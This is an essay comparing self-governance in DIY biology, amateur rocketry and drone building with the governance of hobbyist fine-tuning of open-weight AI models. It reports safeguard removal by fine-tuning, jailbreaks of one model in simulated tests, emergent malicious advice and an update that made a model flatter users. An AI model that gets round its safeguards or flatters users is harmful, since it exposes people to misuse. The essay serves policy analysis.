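# DIY biology, amateur rocketry and home-built drones as precedents for governing open-weight AI

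## Three technical hobbies and the fine-tuning of open models

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer, the company or research group that trained it, publishes the numbers that training produces, called weights. Anyone can then download the model, and run and change it on their own machine. Some people adapt models for a living. Others are hobbyist fine-tuners, who retrain or repackage open models for interest or personal use, outside any company or university. A hobbyist can improve a model's Korean or its horror fiction, and can also remove its safeguards, the trained behaviour that makes it refuse harmful requests.

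Three older hobbies have faced problems similar to those raised by fine-tuning open models at home. DIY biologists edit genes in garages, amateur rocketeers send heavy rockets thousands of feet up, and drone builders fly home-made aircraft in the same sky as airliners. All three hobbies can hurt people who never agreed to take part, and usually no employer supervises the hobbyists. Each hobby has developed some self-governance, meaning rules that a community writes and applies to itself, with or without backing in law. Whether any of those rules can guide people who fine-tune models at home depends on how each rule works and who takes part in each hobby.

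### DIY biology

DIY biology is biological experimentation outside universities, companies and government laboratories. People do it in garages, kitchens and community labs, which are shared, open to the public and usually run by volunteers. *Make your own laboratory* (Eireiner, 2025) mentions gene sequencing, custom biosensors and glow-in-the-dark plants as typical work. The examples in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) include beer that glows because the yeast carries a jellyfish gene, a dog breeder's attempt to correct the mutation that gives Dalmatians bladder stones, and the Open Insulin Project, which started in an Oakland community lab in 2015 and hopes to sell insulin at $7 a vial. A gene-editing kit costs as little as $200.

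DIY biology took shape in Boston, San Francisco and New York in the early 2000s. In 2003 a student competition called iGEM began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that designing a biotechnology product does not take a doctorate. Mac Cowell and Jason Bobe launched the website DIYbio.org to connect scattered experimenters in 2008, though Mehlman and colleagues say 2009. Community labs began opening around the same time, including Genspace in New York and BioCurious in Silicon Valley, which raised $35,000 on Kickstarter to get started.

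Nobody keeps a membership roll for DIY biology, so its size can only be estimated. The groups are often fragile and short of money. In Canada, Eireiner found a Montreal lab that had closed its space indefinitely, an Ottawa group that used to set up its equipment in a public library but was meeting online by 2022, and a Toronto community that seemed to have gone dormant.

Few DIY biologists are beginners. In a 2021 survey, 92 percent of respondents reported at least some college education, and 76 percent held a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. Most of the 23 DIY biologists whom Eireiner interviewed in Britain, Germany and Canada had advanced degrees. But Eireiner recruited through events and personal referrals, and warns that people who work alone or at home may be missing from the sample. The 2021 survey plausibly has the same gap. This matters for anyone studying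 the movement's rules, because those rules are least likely to reach people who work alone at home.

### Amateur rocketry

American amateur rocketry grew quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Adults and children across the United States formed clubs and built rockets fuelled with explosive chemicals. Reports of injuries became common, according to *Everything Old is New Again*, a short history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes model fire codes, judged the hobby "extremely dangerous" and recommended prohibiting it until there were safe launch sites with competent supervisors. Many cities and towns banned home-made rockets. Even so, by the early 1960s the country had more than 5,000 amateur clubs with over 40,000 active members, and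 some of their rockets weighed as much as 75 pounds and could climb more than five miles.

Amateur rocketry became safer once teenagers could buy the dangerous part, the motor, ready-made instead of mixing the chemicals themselves. Orville Carlisle had invented a small model rocket, the "Rock-A-Chute", and in 1957 he wrote about it to G. Harry Stine, who worked on rocket motors and flight safety at the White Sands Proving Ground and had just published a magazine article on rocket safety. Stine advised Carlisle on propellants and precautions, according to The Museum of Flight's *Stine, G. Harry (George Harry), 1928-1997*, and within the year the two had opened Model Missiles, the first manufacturer of model rockets and their motors. Vern Estes developed a machine to mass-produce the motors.

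Stine also founded the National Association of Rocketry (NAR) in 1957 and gave it a safety code. The association soon had to defend model rocketry against the reputation of the older hobby. At one NFPA meeting, a delegation from a western state planned a resolution condemning model rocketry. According to a 1968 NAR newsletter, reproduced in Airplanes and Rockets' *Model Rocketeer, National Association of Rocketry*, a NAR speaker's appearance headed off the resolution, and the NFPA instead invited Stine onto its pyrotechnics committee to help write a code. The newsletter is a partisan source, written partly to persuade members that the leadership had been right to negotiate.

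The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) had over 9,000 active members at the end of 2024, according to its *Message from the President* (2024), and its *About NAR* puts the number of affiliated clubs at about 220. Many more people try the hobby at school. The American Rocketry Challenge drew 1,107 student teams in 2026, and more than 100,000 students have competed since it began, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Gabriel Chapter Recruits, Talks STEM at American Rocketry Challenge Final* (2026).

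The other national body, the Tripoli Rocketry Association, began in December 1964 as a science club of junior high school students in Rillton, Pennsylvania. Its name comes partly from gold coins from Tripoli, Lebanon, that a member donated to pay for experiments. Early members built metal rockets and burned zinc with sulphur, or sugar with potassium nitrate. By the early 1980s, flyers who wanted bigger rockets were meeting at a series of launches in Ohio known as LDRS, for "Large Dangerous Rocket Ships". In April 1985 a group of them met in Cincinnati, with manufacturers' backing, to found a national organisation. After arguing until nearly three in the morning and making little progress, they agreed to expand Tripoli, by then a Pittsburgh club with a bank account and about eighteen members.

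The Tripoli Rocketry Association, incorporated in 1986, is devoted to high-power rocketry, the part of the hobby above the size and motor limits for model rockets. Its *Membership in Tripoli* lists college students, construction workers, medical staff and truck drivers among its members, who come from the United States and 22 other countries. NAR also covers high-power rocketry. In 2024 its president described a flight in which an experienced team sent a nine-foot rocket weighing over 50 pounds to about 9,000 feet. The airframe failed to separate, came down at full speed and buried about six feet of its length in the Nevada desert, several hundred yards from the spectators.

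### Home-built drones

The main organisation on the drone side, the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), long predates drones. At the 1935 national model aircraft championships in Detroit, leading aeromodellers agreed they wanted a "self-governing body" of experts, and a year later they founded what became the AMA. *90 Years of AMA* (Silvers, 2026) reports that it now has more than 195,000 members and 2,500 chartered clubs. The AMA owns a 1,100-acre flying site in Muncie, Indiana. Its members volunteer as safety officers, contest directors and introductory pilot instructors (Academy of Model Aeronautics, *FAA Drone Safety Day 2026*, 2026).

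Home-built drones came partly out of hobby electronics. A multirotor drone is unstable, and a person cannot adjust its motors hundreds of times a second, so it needs a flight controller, a small circuit board whose software reads motion sensors and sets the motor speeds. Open-source autopilot projects such as ArduPilot and PX4 publish that software for free, and anyone can load it onto a cheap board, alter it and share the altered version. A drone with a satellite-positioning receiver can also fly a planned route by itself.

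First-person-view builders solder together light, fast machines and fly them, often in races, through goggles that show live video from a camera on the nose. They overlap with the AMA, which hosts races of the MultiGP drone league at Muncie, but a builder can order parts, download software and fly without joining a club. The AMA's membership is therefore a poor measure of how many people build drones, since it includes flyers of gliders and balsa aeroplanes and leaves out builders who learned from videos and forums and never joined. People also no longer need to build a drone to fly one. As the FAA observes, anyone can now buy a drone in a big-box store, unpack it and begin flying.

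### Weights, adapters and compressed copies

The weights of a language model are a file of numbers, often billions of them. When someone types a question, the computer converts the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights in many successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The file contains no list of rules that a person could read and edit.

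*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of an open model into three stages. In pre-training, by far the most expensive stage, the developer starts from scratch and adjusts the model's numerical weights over an enormous body of text until the model predicts that text well. In post-training, the developer uses sample instructions, good answers and human ratings to make the model follow requests, and adds safeguards. The last stage is reuse after release, when outsiders modify the model and often publish their versions on a model hub, a website for sharing models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held almost two million models in 2025.

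Hobbyists can do even the first stage on a small scale. For *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) trained a family of small models from scratch for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars of rented time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. One model, with 500 million weights, took about 13 hours to train on eight data-centre GPUs and runs on a laptop's ordinary processor. But the models that beat it in their tests had trained on 7.5 to 900 times as much text, so a hobbyist who wants a capable model starts from someone else's weights.

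Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how an existing model behaves. It uses the same procedure as the original training, in which the computer shows the model an example, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The obstacle is memory. A model with 8 billion weights fills 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight. To adjust all of them, the computer must also hold a correction for every weight and a running record of earlier corrections. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per weight in total, or 128 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32.

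Small adapters avoid this problem. The most popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If one layer of the model is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers *W*, it has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is a 4,096 by 8 grid and *A* is an 8 by 4,096 grid. The product *BA* is a correction the same size as *W*, but *B* and *A* together contain only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. Training requires the extra bookkeeping only for those numbers. The correction cannot take every form, but it is flexible enough for many purposes. The finished adapter can be a file of a few dozen megabytes. Its maker can publish it alone, for use with the original model, or add it to the weights and publish the whole model. For example, one of the HobbyLM builders released a LoRA adapter that lets the project's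 largest language model operate a Mac.

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with less precision, commonly about four bits instead of sixteen, much as a photograph can use fewer shades of grey. The 8-billion-weight model then shrinks from 16 gigabytes to roughly 4, but loses some accuracy. Hobbyists also train adapters on top of compressed models.

With these methods, a home computer can do a lot. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that small models are more often tuned to do well on benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. The largest open models do not fit on such a card, but they lag less. Epoch AI reported in May that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

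*The LLM Time Machine*, a personal benchmarking project, compares the best open models that run on one MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between September 2024 and April 2026, the top score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 71 to 86. The best model at the end of that period had 27 billion weights, down from 72 billion, and ran almost three times as fast. These are one enthusiast's measurements on an expensive laptop, and exam scores overstate the abilities of small models, but Epoch AI's figures show a trend in the same direction.

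Changing a model is still harder than running one. In the Hugging Face discussions analysed in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning come from people who need help with the process. The discussions centre on smaller models, and users often report running out of GPU memory on both consumer and professional hardware. Modified models are still widely downloaded. Longpre and colleagues, in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), attribute 21 percent of model downloads to fine-tuned derivatives, 16 percent to further pre-trained models and 4 percent to quantised copies. Companies also publish derivatives, so these shares reflect how much adaptation takes place but give little indication of how many hobbyists do it.

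### The hobbyists of r/LocalLLaMA

The best account of these hobbyists is *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open models on their own hardware. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts into topics, chose 23 relevant topics and closely read 134 of the most-discussed posts (one passage of the paper gives 124). Of these, 55 are about what openness means and why people adopt open models, and 79 are about how members develop and share their work.

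The method favours topics that provoke argument, and a single researcher coded the data. Participation is also uneven, with at least half of the commenters in the sample commenting only once. The forum mixes casual users and professionals with enthusiasts, and many members run models without fine-tuning them. The study is therefore good evidence of what the forum's vocal members want and think, but it doesn't represent the whole membership.

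Above all, they want control. Companies that rent out closed models can alter them without notice, and one member complained that such updates had broken their workflows. A model on a user's own disk stays the same. Running it locally also keeps data on the user's machine, which one member who used models in therapy needed in order to protect patients' privacy. Members' estimates differed on whether running models locally saves money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to break even against OpenAI's prices. Owning the hardware does make experiments feel free, since no provider charges for each use.

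Members also resent safeguards. They called commercial models' filters paternalistic, and one said that a model made safe by limiting it is like "a dull knife that can't cut". Fine-tuned models without such limits are popular for horror stories and erotic role-play. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers who write about open models list the removal of safeguards as a risk, while these users seek it out as a benefit.

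Much of the forum's activity involves sharing unfinished work. Members post fine-tuned models, training data, quantised copies, test results and software tools, and others complain, suggest fixes or take over the work. When one member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, several others donated computing time to produce versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, which they shared in various compressed formats. Another member, tired of updates that broke things, made a separate, more stable version of a popular program for running models. Lee and colleagues stress that all this happened without formal coordination, and they mention no membership dues or safety officer.

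The members in the sample were mostly hostile to regulation. They saw little danger in unrestricted fine-tuning because, in their view, bad actors will exist whether or not models are available. Some suspected that large companies were using talk of safety to seek control. But the members did not want uncontrolled distribution either. Some argued that if the law drove models off trusted sites like Hugging Face, people would turn to black-market copies, and that a file from "a random torrent" deserves far less trust.

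### What makes one field a precedent for another

A precedent here means a rule or institution that one group tried under known circumstances, with results that another group can examine before it tries the same. This is looser than the legal sense, in which a precedent binds later courts. Failures also count as precedents. The town bans on home-made rockets are a discouraging one, because many Americans were in rocket clubs a few years later.

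The FAA has treated amateur rocketry as a precedent for drones. Its 1963 rule on amateur rockets forbade launches at night, in controlled airspace and within 1,500 feet of people not involved in the launch. Its 2016 rule for small drones required daylight and, in most controlled airspace, permission from air traffic control, and it forbade flight over uninvolved people. The agency drew this comparison in hindsight, and the resemblance does not prove that the drafters of the 2016 rule worked from the 1963 text. But the resemblance makes sense, because rockets and drones can both hit aircraft or fall on people, and keeping them away from aircraft and bystanders lowers that risk.

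Other rules depend on someone controlling access to a thing people need. In 1986 the Tripoli Rocketry Association introduced a membership card that gave its members legal access to a class of larger motors. The card had force because flyers needed those motors and could not lawfully obtain them without it. Whether the card is a precedent for fine-tuning depends on whether a person with a downloaded model and a gaming graphics card needs anything that someone else can refuse to provide.

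## How model weights differ from rockets, drones and microbes

Tripoli's membership card worked because the association had something to withhold. Visibility, scarcity and bounded harm also help a hobby enforce its own rules. A rule can survive if some of these four conditions are missing, but each missing one removes either a reason to obey the rule or a way to notice violations.

### The four conditions

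Visibility means that someone else sees the act before or while it happens. A safety officer who inspects a rocket on the pad can still stop the launch. Most people also take more care in front of their friends, even when nobody intervenes.

Scarcity means that the activity uses up something the hobbyist must replace. A rocket motor burns its propellant in seconds, so a flyer must return to a seller for each new flight, and the seller can ask for proof of training each time. A rule on propellant sales can therefore be applied for every flight, rather than only once, as with a one-time purchase.

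A community can punish hobbyists who break its rules by taking away something they want, such as access to a launch field, a laboratory bench or insurance. If it controls nothing they want, it can only express disapproval.

Harm is limited when accidents are small, local and traceable. The heavy rocket that crashed in the Nevada desert came down well away from the spectators, and everyone there knew whose it was. A hobby can improve its rules after many failures of that kind, but not if its first serious accident is a catastrophe or if nobody can tell which member caused it.

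Much of this overlaps with the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities run fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without a private owner or a state in charge. Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted tended to have clear rules about who belonged, monitors who answered to the members, and heavier penalties for more serious offences. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies these principles to AI and treats training data, weights and computing power as resources that a community can hold in common.

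Weights fit this scheme awkwardly, because downloading a model doesn't use it up, whereas one villager's catch leaves fewer fish for the others. Garrido-Merchán replies, fairly, that the work around a file is scarce even if the file isn't, since someone has to host, document and maintain it. The r/LocalLLaMA members who donated computing time to WizardVicunaLM could have refused it to a project they thought reckless, but they couldn't have stopped a person who already had the file and a good enough graphics card.

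Rocketry comes closest to meeting all four conditions, and fine-tuning at home is the furthest from doing so.

| Condition | Rocketry | Home-built drones | DIY biology | Fine-tuning at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Mostly met: a big rocket is loud, needs a large field and usually flies in front of other members | Partly met: people nearby can see or hear a drone but often can't tell who is flying it | Partly met: members of a community lab see each other's work, but nobody sees into a garage | Not met: training leaves no sign outside the computer, and others see the result only if its maker publishes it |
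| Scarcity | Met: every flight burns propellant | Mostly unmet: batteries recharge, and a builder needs new parts mainly after a crash | Partly met: experiments use up chemicals and ordered DNA, but living cultures regrow | Not met: training and copying leave the original file intact |
| Something to withhold | Met: the associations control access to large motors and organised launches | Partly met: clubs control flying sites and races, but a builder can fly elsewhere | Partly met: labs control benches and suppliers can refuse orders, but a home worker with a kit may need neither again | Barely met: a hub can delete a page and a forum can ban a member, but downloaded files keep working |
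| Bounded harm | Mostly met: a crash happens near the launch site and leaves wreckage to examine | Mostly met: most crashes are small and local, though a collision with an airliner would not be | Partly met: most projects use harmless organisms, but a dangerous one could spread far from its source | Not met for dangerous models: copies spread widely, and the victim may never learn which model played a part |

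These scores are for typical cases, and some cases differ. A hobbyist who rents GPUs instead of owning one has a supplier who could refuse service, and there is little harm to limit from a model fine-tuned for better Korean.

Even a harmless project can go wrong without its maker noticing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards during fine-tuning, and standard tests often missed the change. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, describe models that began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A rocketeer finds out within a minute that a parachute has failed, but a hobbyist who has damaged a model's safeguards may publish the model and collect thousands of downloads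 without ever finding out.

### Why biology is the closer comparison

Unlike a rocket, yeast can reproduce. A home brewer with the glowing strain can give a friend a spoonful, and the friend can grow more without going back to the supplier. In good laboratory conditions, the common gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide about every 20 minutes. At that rate, one cell would become roughly a billion after thirty divisions, or ten hours, if food and space held out. A supplier can therefore check the first order but not the batches grown from it. The same is true of a model file, because anyone who has it can copy it.

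A falling rocket endangers people within a radius that a safety officer can measure beforehand, but an infectious organism or a dangerous model can pass from stranger to stranger and reach people in another country months later. By then it may be impossible to trace where it started, and punishing the person responsible would not bring back the copies.

Microbes mutate, need food and often do badly outside the laboratory, whereas a model file can be copied exactly and kept indefinitely. But a model spreads only when people or their software copy it, while microbes can spread without human help. Someone who downloads a DNA sequence still has to make the DNA and get it working in a cell, but they could run a downloaded model straight away. Biology therefore shows why checks before release matter so much, but its checks on physical materials have no obvious equivalent for AI once the weights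 have been released.

### Copying, recall and the source of a model's abilities

A compressed model of the kind hobbyists run at home fits on a cheap memory stick. Making another copy costs almost nothing, and the copy is as good as the original.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could delete its own page for the model, but everyone with a copy could keep using and sharing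 the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model and cannot make them install a corrected version. Many r/LocalLLaMA members see the permanence of release as a benefit.

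Most of what a fine-tuned model can do comes from its developer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, when they process trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning on a hobbyist's few thousand examples mostly changes how the model uses that knowledge, such as its tone, its format and which requests it fulfils. Modest further training can sometimes raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised, but a hobbyist will not bring a weak model up to expert level in virology.

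A code of conduct for fine-tuners governs people who add relatively little to a model's abilities. The developer makes the larger decision, about what the model knows, before any hobbyist is involved. Rocketry is similarly divided between the motor manufacturer and the flyer, but the manufacturer can reconsider its decision with every motor it sells.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models give some warning of what anyone will later be able to download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that leading open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking skills by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

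The two ends of the estimate come from different tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also tested whether models could plan and carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far there as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

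AISI cautioned in July that open models might not match the sudden jump in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring, but one had done so by the end of the year. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI's open model did as well on three new simulated networks as a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the time lag between closed and open models had stayed about the same, while the hacking ability of open models had grown.

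Other measurements give somewhat different figures, since each depends on the tests used and on which closed model counts as the match. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier in early December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

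These figures don't apply to a gaming PC, which can't hold the largest open models. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from adapting those models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. That concentration offers less protection than it seems to, because one such group can publish an altered model for others to use, and people who can't run it at home can rent a computer that can. A gap of four to seven months is the time a hobby community has to revise its rules before a new level of ability becomes public, and most volunteer committees would find that short.

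### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a model only repeats what a search engine, a textbook or an earlier open model already offers, withholding it achieves little. Some r/LocalLLaMA members made a rough version of this argument against regulation.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they deliberately trained OpenAI's gpt-oss for biological and cyber misuse before its release and compared it with other open and closed models. They judged the marginal risk of release to be small, but acknowledged that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in a real attack and that they lacked the capacity to train every rival model in the same way. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest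 in a low estimate, but it published more of this testing than most developers do.

GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with the view that open models add little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, but note that defenders can use the model too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

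Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, using about $1,000 of computing, could work out attacks on the Firefox browser from published security fixes before those fixes reached users. This is good evidence of what the model can do, but its marginal risk also depends on what attackers could do without it. A skilled criminal might have managed the same attack without AI, but a less skilled one might not have.

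Much of the disagreement comes from that choice of baseline. An open model months behind the best closed models looks unremarkable when compared with their abilities, but it can add a great deal to what their safeguards let a stranger do. Comparing it with what the safeguards allow seems better for judging misuse, provided that the safeguards hold.

Small additions to risk also accumulate. If each release raises total risk by 5 percent, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the total is 63 percent higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The OpenAI researchers gave this as a reason to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

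In October 2026, a wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. A rise in disclosed vulnerabilities may reflect discoveries by defenders as well as attackers, and it doesn't show how much open models contributed.

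The marginal-risk argument is stronger for an individual hobbyist, because once someone has published a version of a model without safeguards, a second such version adds almost no risk. But the argument excuses everyone except the first person to publish, so a community that accepts it will struggle to write any rule about what its members publish.

### Research on tamper-resistant models

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Researchers working on tamper resistance try to make removal so slow, expensive or damaging to the model that few people bother.

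One approach adds defences after pre-training, either by training the model to withstand hostile changes or by trying to erase dangerous knowledge, which is known as unlearning. Developers often report that their defences hold against thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked them. The two figures use different units, since one step can include many examples, but the outside results are discouraging. Defences that lasted longer also tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

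Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model can learn from it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. Casper and colleagues report in a later review that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train the model, and that the filtered model resisted thousands of steps of retraining. The filter also removed many harmless documents. The two papers share their leading authors, so the review is not independent, but others agree on the main point. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose statement of research priorities drew on more than 100 contributors, call filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

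The sceptics have good evidence too. OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also answer dangerous questions if someone gives it a document containing the answer. Casper and colleagues concede that even thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though getting suitable training data may be harder. Tamper resistance also has to defeat the most capable attacker, because everyone else can download the modified model that person publishes, whereas a difficult launch procedure deters each rocketeer separately.

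Encryption might let developers keep some control over a published model by making it run only with a key, which they could refuse to people who broke their terms. But current methods for running a model while it stays encrypted can handle only tens of millions of weights, and even small hobby models often have billions. Developers can already stage a release. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This gave Z.ai time to learn and reconsider, but the model it released still had the safeguards that Anthropic found easy to bypass.

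Filtering training data need not spoil what most hobbyists enjoy. It seems to work best on whole fields of technical knowledge and poorly on simple habits such as rude language, so a developer could leave out much of the material on biological weapons and still release a model that writes gruesome horror stories. Hacking is harder to filter out, because the knowledge that helps someone break into a program also helps its owner repair it.

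## Written codes of conduct

Developers decide what to filter out of a model and how to release it. After that, safety depends partly on how hobbyists behave, and all three older hobbies have tried to influence behaviour with written codes. Some clauses in these codes state values and others set limits. A clause sets a limit if an onlooker could tell that someone had broken it.

### The DIYbio codes of 2011

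In 2011 the network DIYbio.org organised two congresses to draft a code of ethics. Delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics in May. Members of North American groups, including Genspace, BioCurious and LA Biohackers, met in San Francisco in July. Each congress produced its own draft, and DIYbio still publishes both.

The American and European drafts share five headings: open access, transparency, education, safety and peaceful purposes. The full safety clause in both is "Adopt safe practices." The Americans added a clause on respecting the environment and another in praise of tinkering, for a total of seven. The Europeans wrote ten, including modesty ("Know you don't know everything"), a promise to answer other people's concerns honestly, and accountability for upholding the code, though they didn't specify to whom. They were also slightly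 firmer about weapons, writing that biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes where the Americans wrote "should".

Hardly any of the code is specific enough for an onlooker to tell whether someone has followed it. One biologist may take "safe practices" to mean wearing gloves, while another may take it to mean sterilising all waste before it leaves the room. Building a biological weapon would plainly break the clause on peaceful purposes, but by then police action would matter more than the code.

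The drafters were writing partly for outsiders. The Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival* describes a movement that the media portrayed as lone wolves in basements and that needed to prove it had ethical oversight. A list of values serves that purpose, and two congresses could probably agree on values more easily than on laboratory procedures.

A vague clause can also be enough for readers who already know what it means. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* (Erikainen, 2022) mentions the argument that DIY biologists who are also professional scientists bring safety habits from their day jobs. "Adopt safe practices" is a reminder for them, but it doesn't help a beginner who has a gene-editing kit and no training.

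Nobody has formally revised either draft since 2011, although DIYbio invites groups to adapt them. Researchers first showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used to edit genes, so the drafters did not have it in mind. Still, nothing in their text has become wrong, because a clause without a number or a named material never goes out of date, so nobody has to meet again to debate it.

### The model rocket safety code

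The National Association of Rocketry's *Model Rocket Safety Code* has eleven clauses, most of them pledges beginning "I will". Flyers promise to use only lightweight, non-metal parts for the nose, body and fins, and only certified, commercially made motors. Many of the other clauses contain numbers, including a limit on total impulse, which is a motor's average thrust multiplied by its burn time, measured in newton-seconds.

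The motor manufacturer Estes printed a version approved by the association, dated February 1970, with fourteen clauses and a line for the flyer's signature. Comparing the two texts shows how the rules changed.

| Subject | 1970 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | No launches in "high winds" | No launches above 20 mph |
| Distance from the pad | 10 feet | 15 feet for motors up to size D, 30 feet for larger ones |
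| Launch angle | Within 30 degrees of vertical | Unchanged |
| Rocket weight | Up to 453 grams | Up to 1,500 grams |
| Motor | Up to 113 grams of propellant | Up to 125 grams of propellant and 320 newton-seconds |
| Approaching an unlaunched rocket | Remove the safety key or disconnect the battery first | The same, and wait 60 seconds after the last attempt |
| Launch site | Clear of anything that burns easily | No dry grass near the pad, and minimum dimensions of 50 to 1,500 feet, depending on the motor |
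| Payload | No explosive warhead, and nothing "intended to be flammable" | Nothing flammable or explosive |

Flyers can now use a wind gauge to settle whether the wind is high, a question they could only judge for themselves in 1970. The payload rule changed less, but the change is just as useful because an onlooker no longer has to guess what the flyer intended.

The rules became more exact, but not all of them became stricter. The weight limit more than tripled, while the safety distance increased with motor size. The National Association of Rocketry explains that the distances allow for an exploding motor or a rocket that veers off course, and that flyers should stand further back from unusual designs. Because the reason is recorded, a later committee can work out whether a distance such as 30 feet is still enough.

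The National Association of Rocketry revises its codes, though not often. The opening clauses of *The NAR Model Rocket Safety Code* (2012) are the same as those in today's version. The association significantly changed its separate code for high-power rockets after studying launch-range safety in 2005, according to its *Rocket Safety*.

Some clauses are still vague. Flyers promise not to launch "near airplanes" or retrieve a rocket from "other dangerous places". Nobody at the field can see whether a flyer tampered with a motor at home, either. But a safety officer can check most hazards before launch by looking or by using a scale or tape measure.

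The code's effect on accidents is harder to establish. The association counts more than 500 million launches since 1957 and credits the code with almost eliminating injuries. But factory-made motors went on sale the same year the code appeared, so hobbyists no longer had to make their own, which was the most dangerous job in the hobby. There is also almost no comparison group, because manufacturers include the code with every kit and motor, and some officials, such as California's Orange County Fire Authority, enforce many of the same clauses as fire rules.

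### The drone associations' guidelines

American hobbyists can fly a drone without FAA certification only if they meet several legal conditions, including following the safety guidelines of a community-based organization, a model-flying association that the FAA recognises. The FAA lists four such organizations: the Academy of Model Aeronautics, the First Person View Freedom Coalition, the Flite Test Community Association and STEM+C. Flyers don't have to join any of them, but they should be able to tell an inspector or police officer whose guidelines they are following, according to the FAA's *Exception for Limited Recreational Operations of Unmanned Aircraft* (2025).

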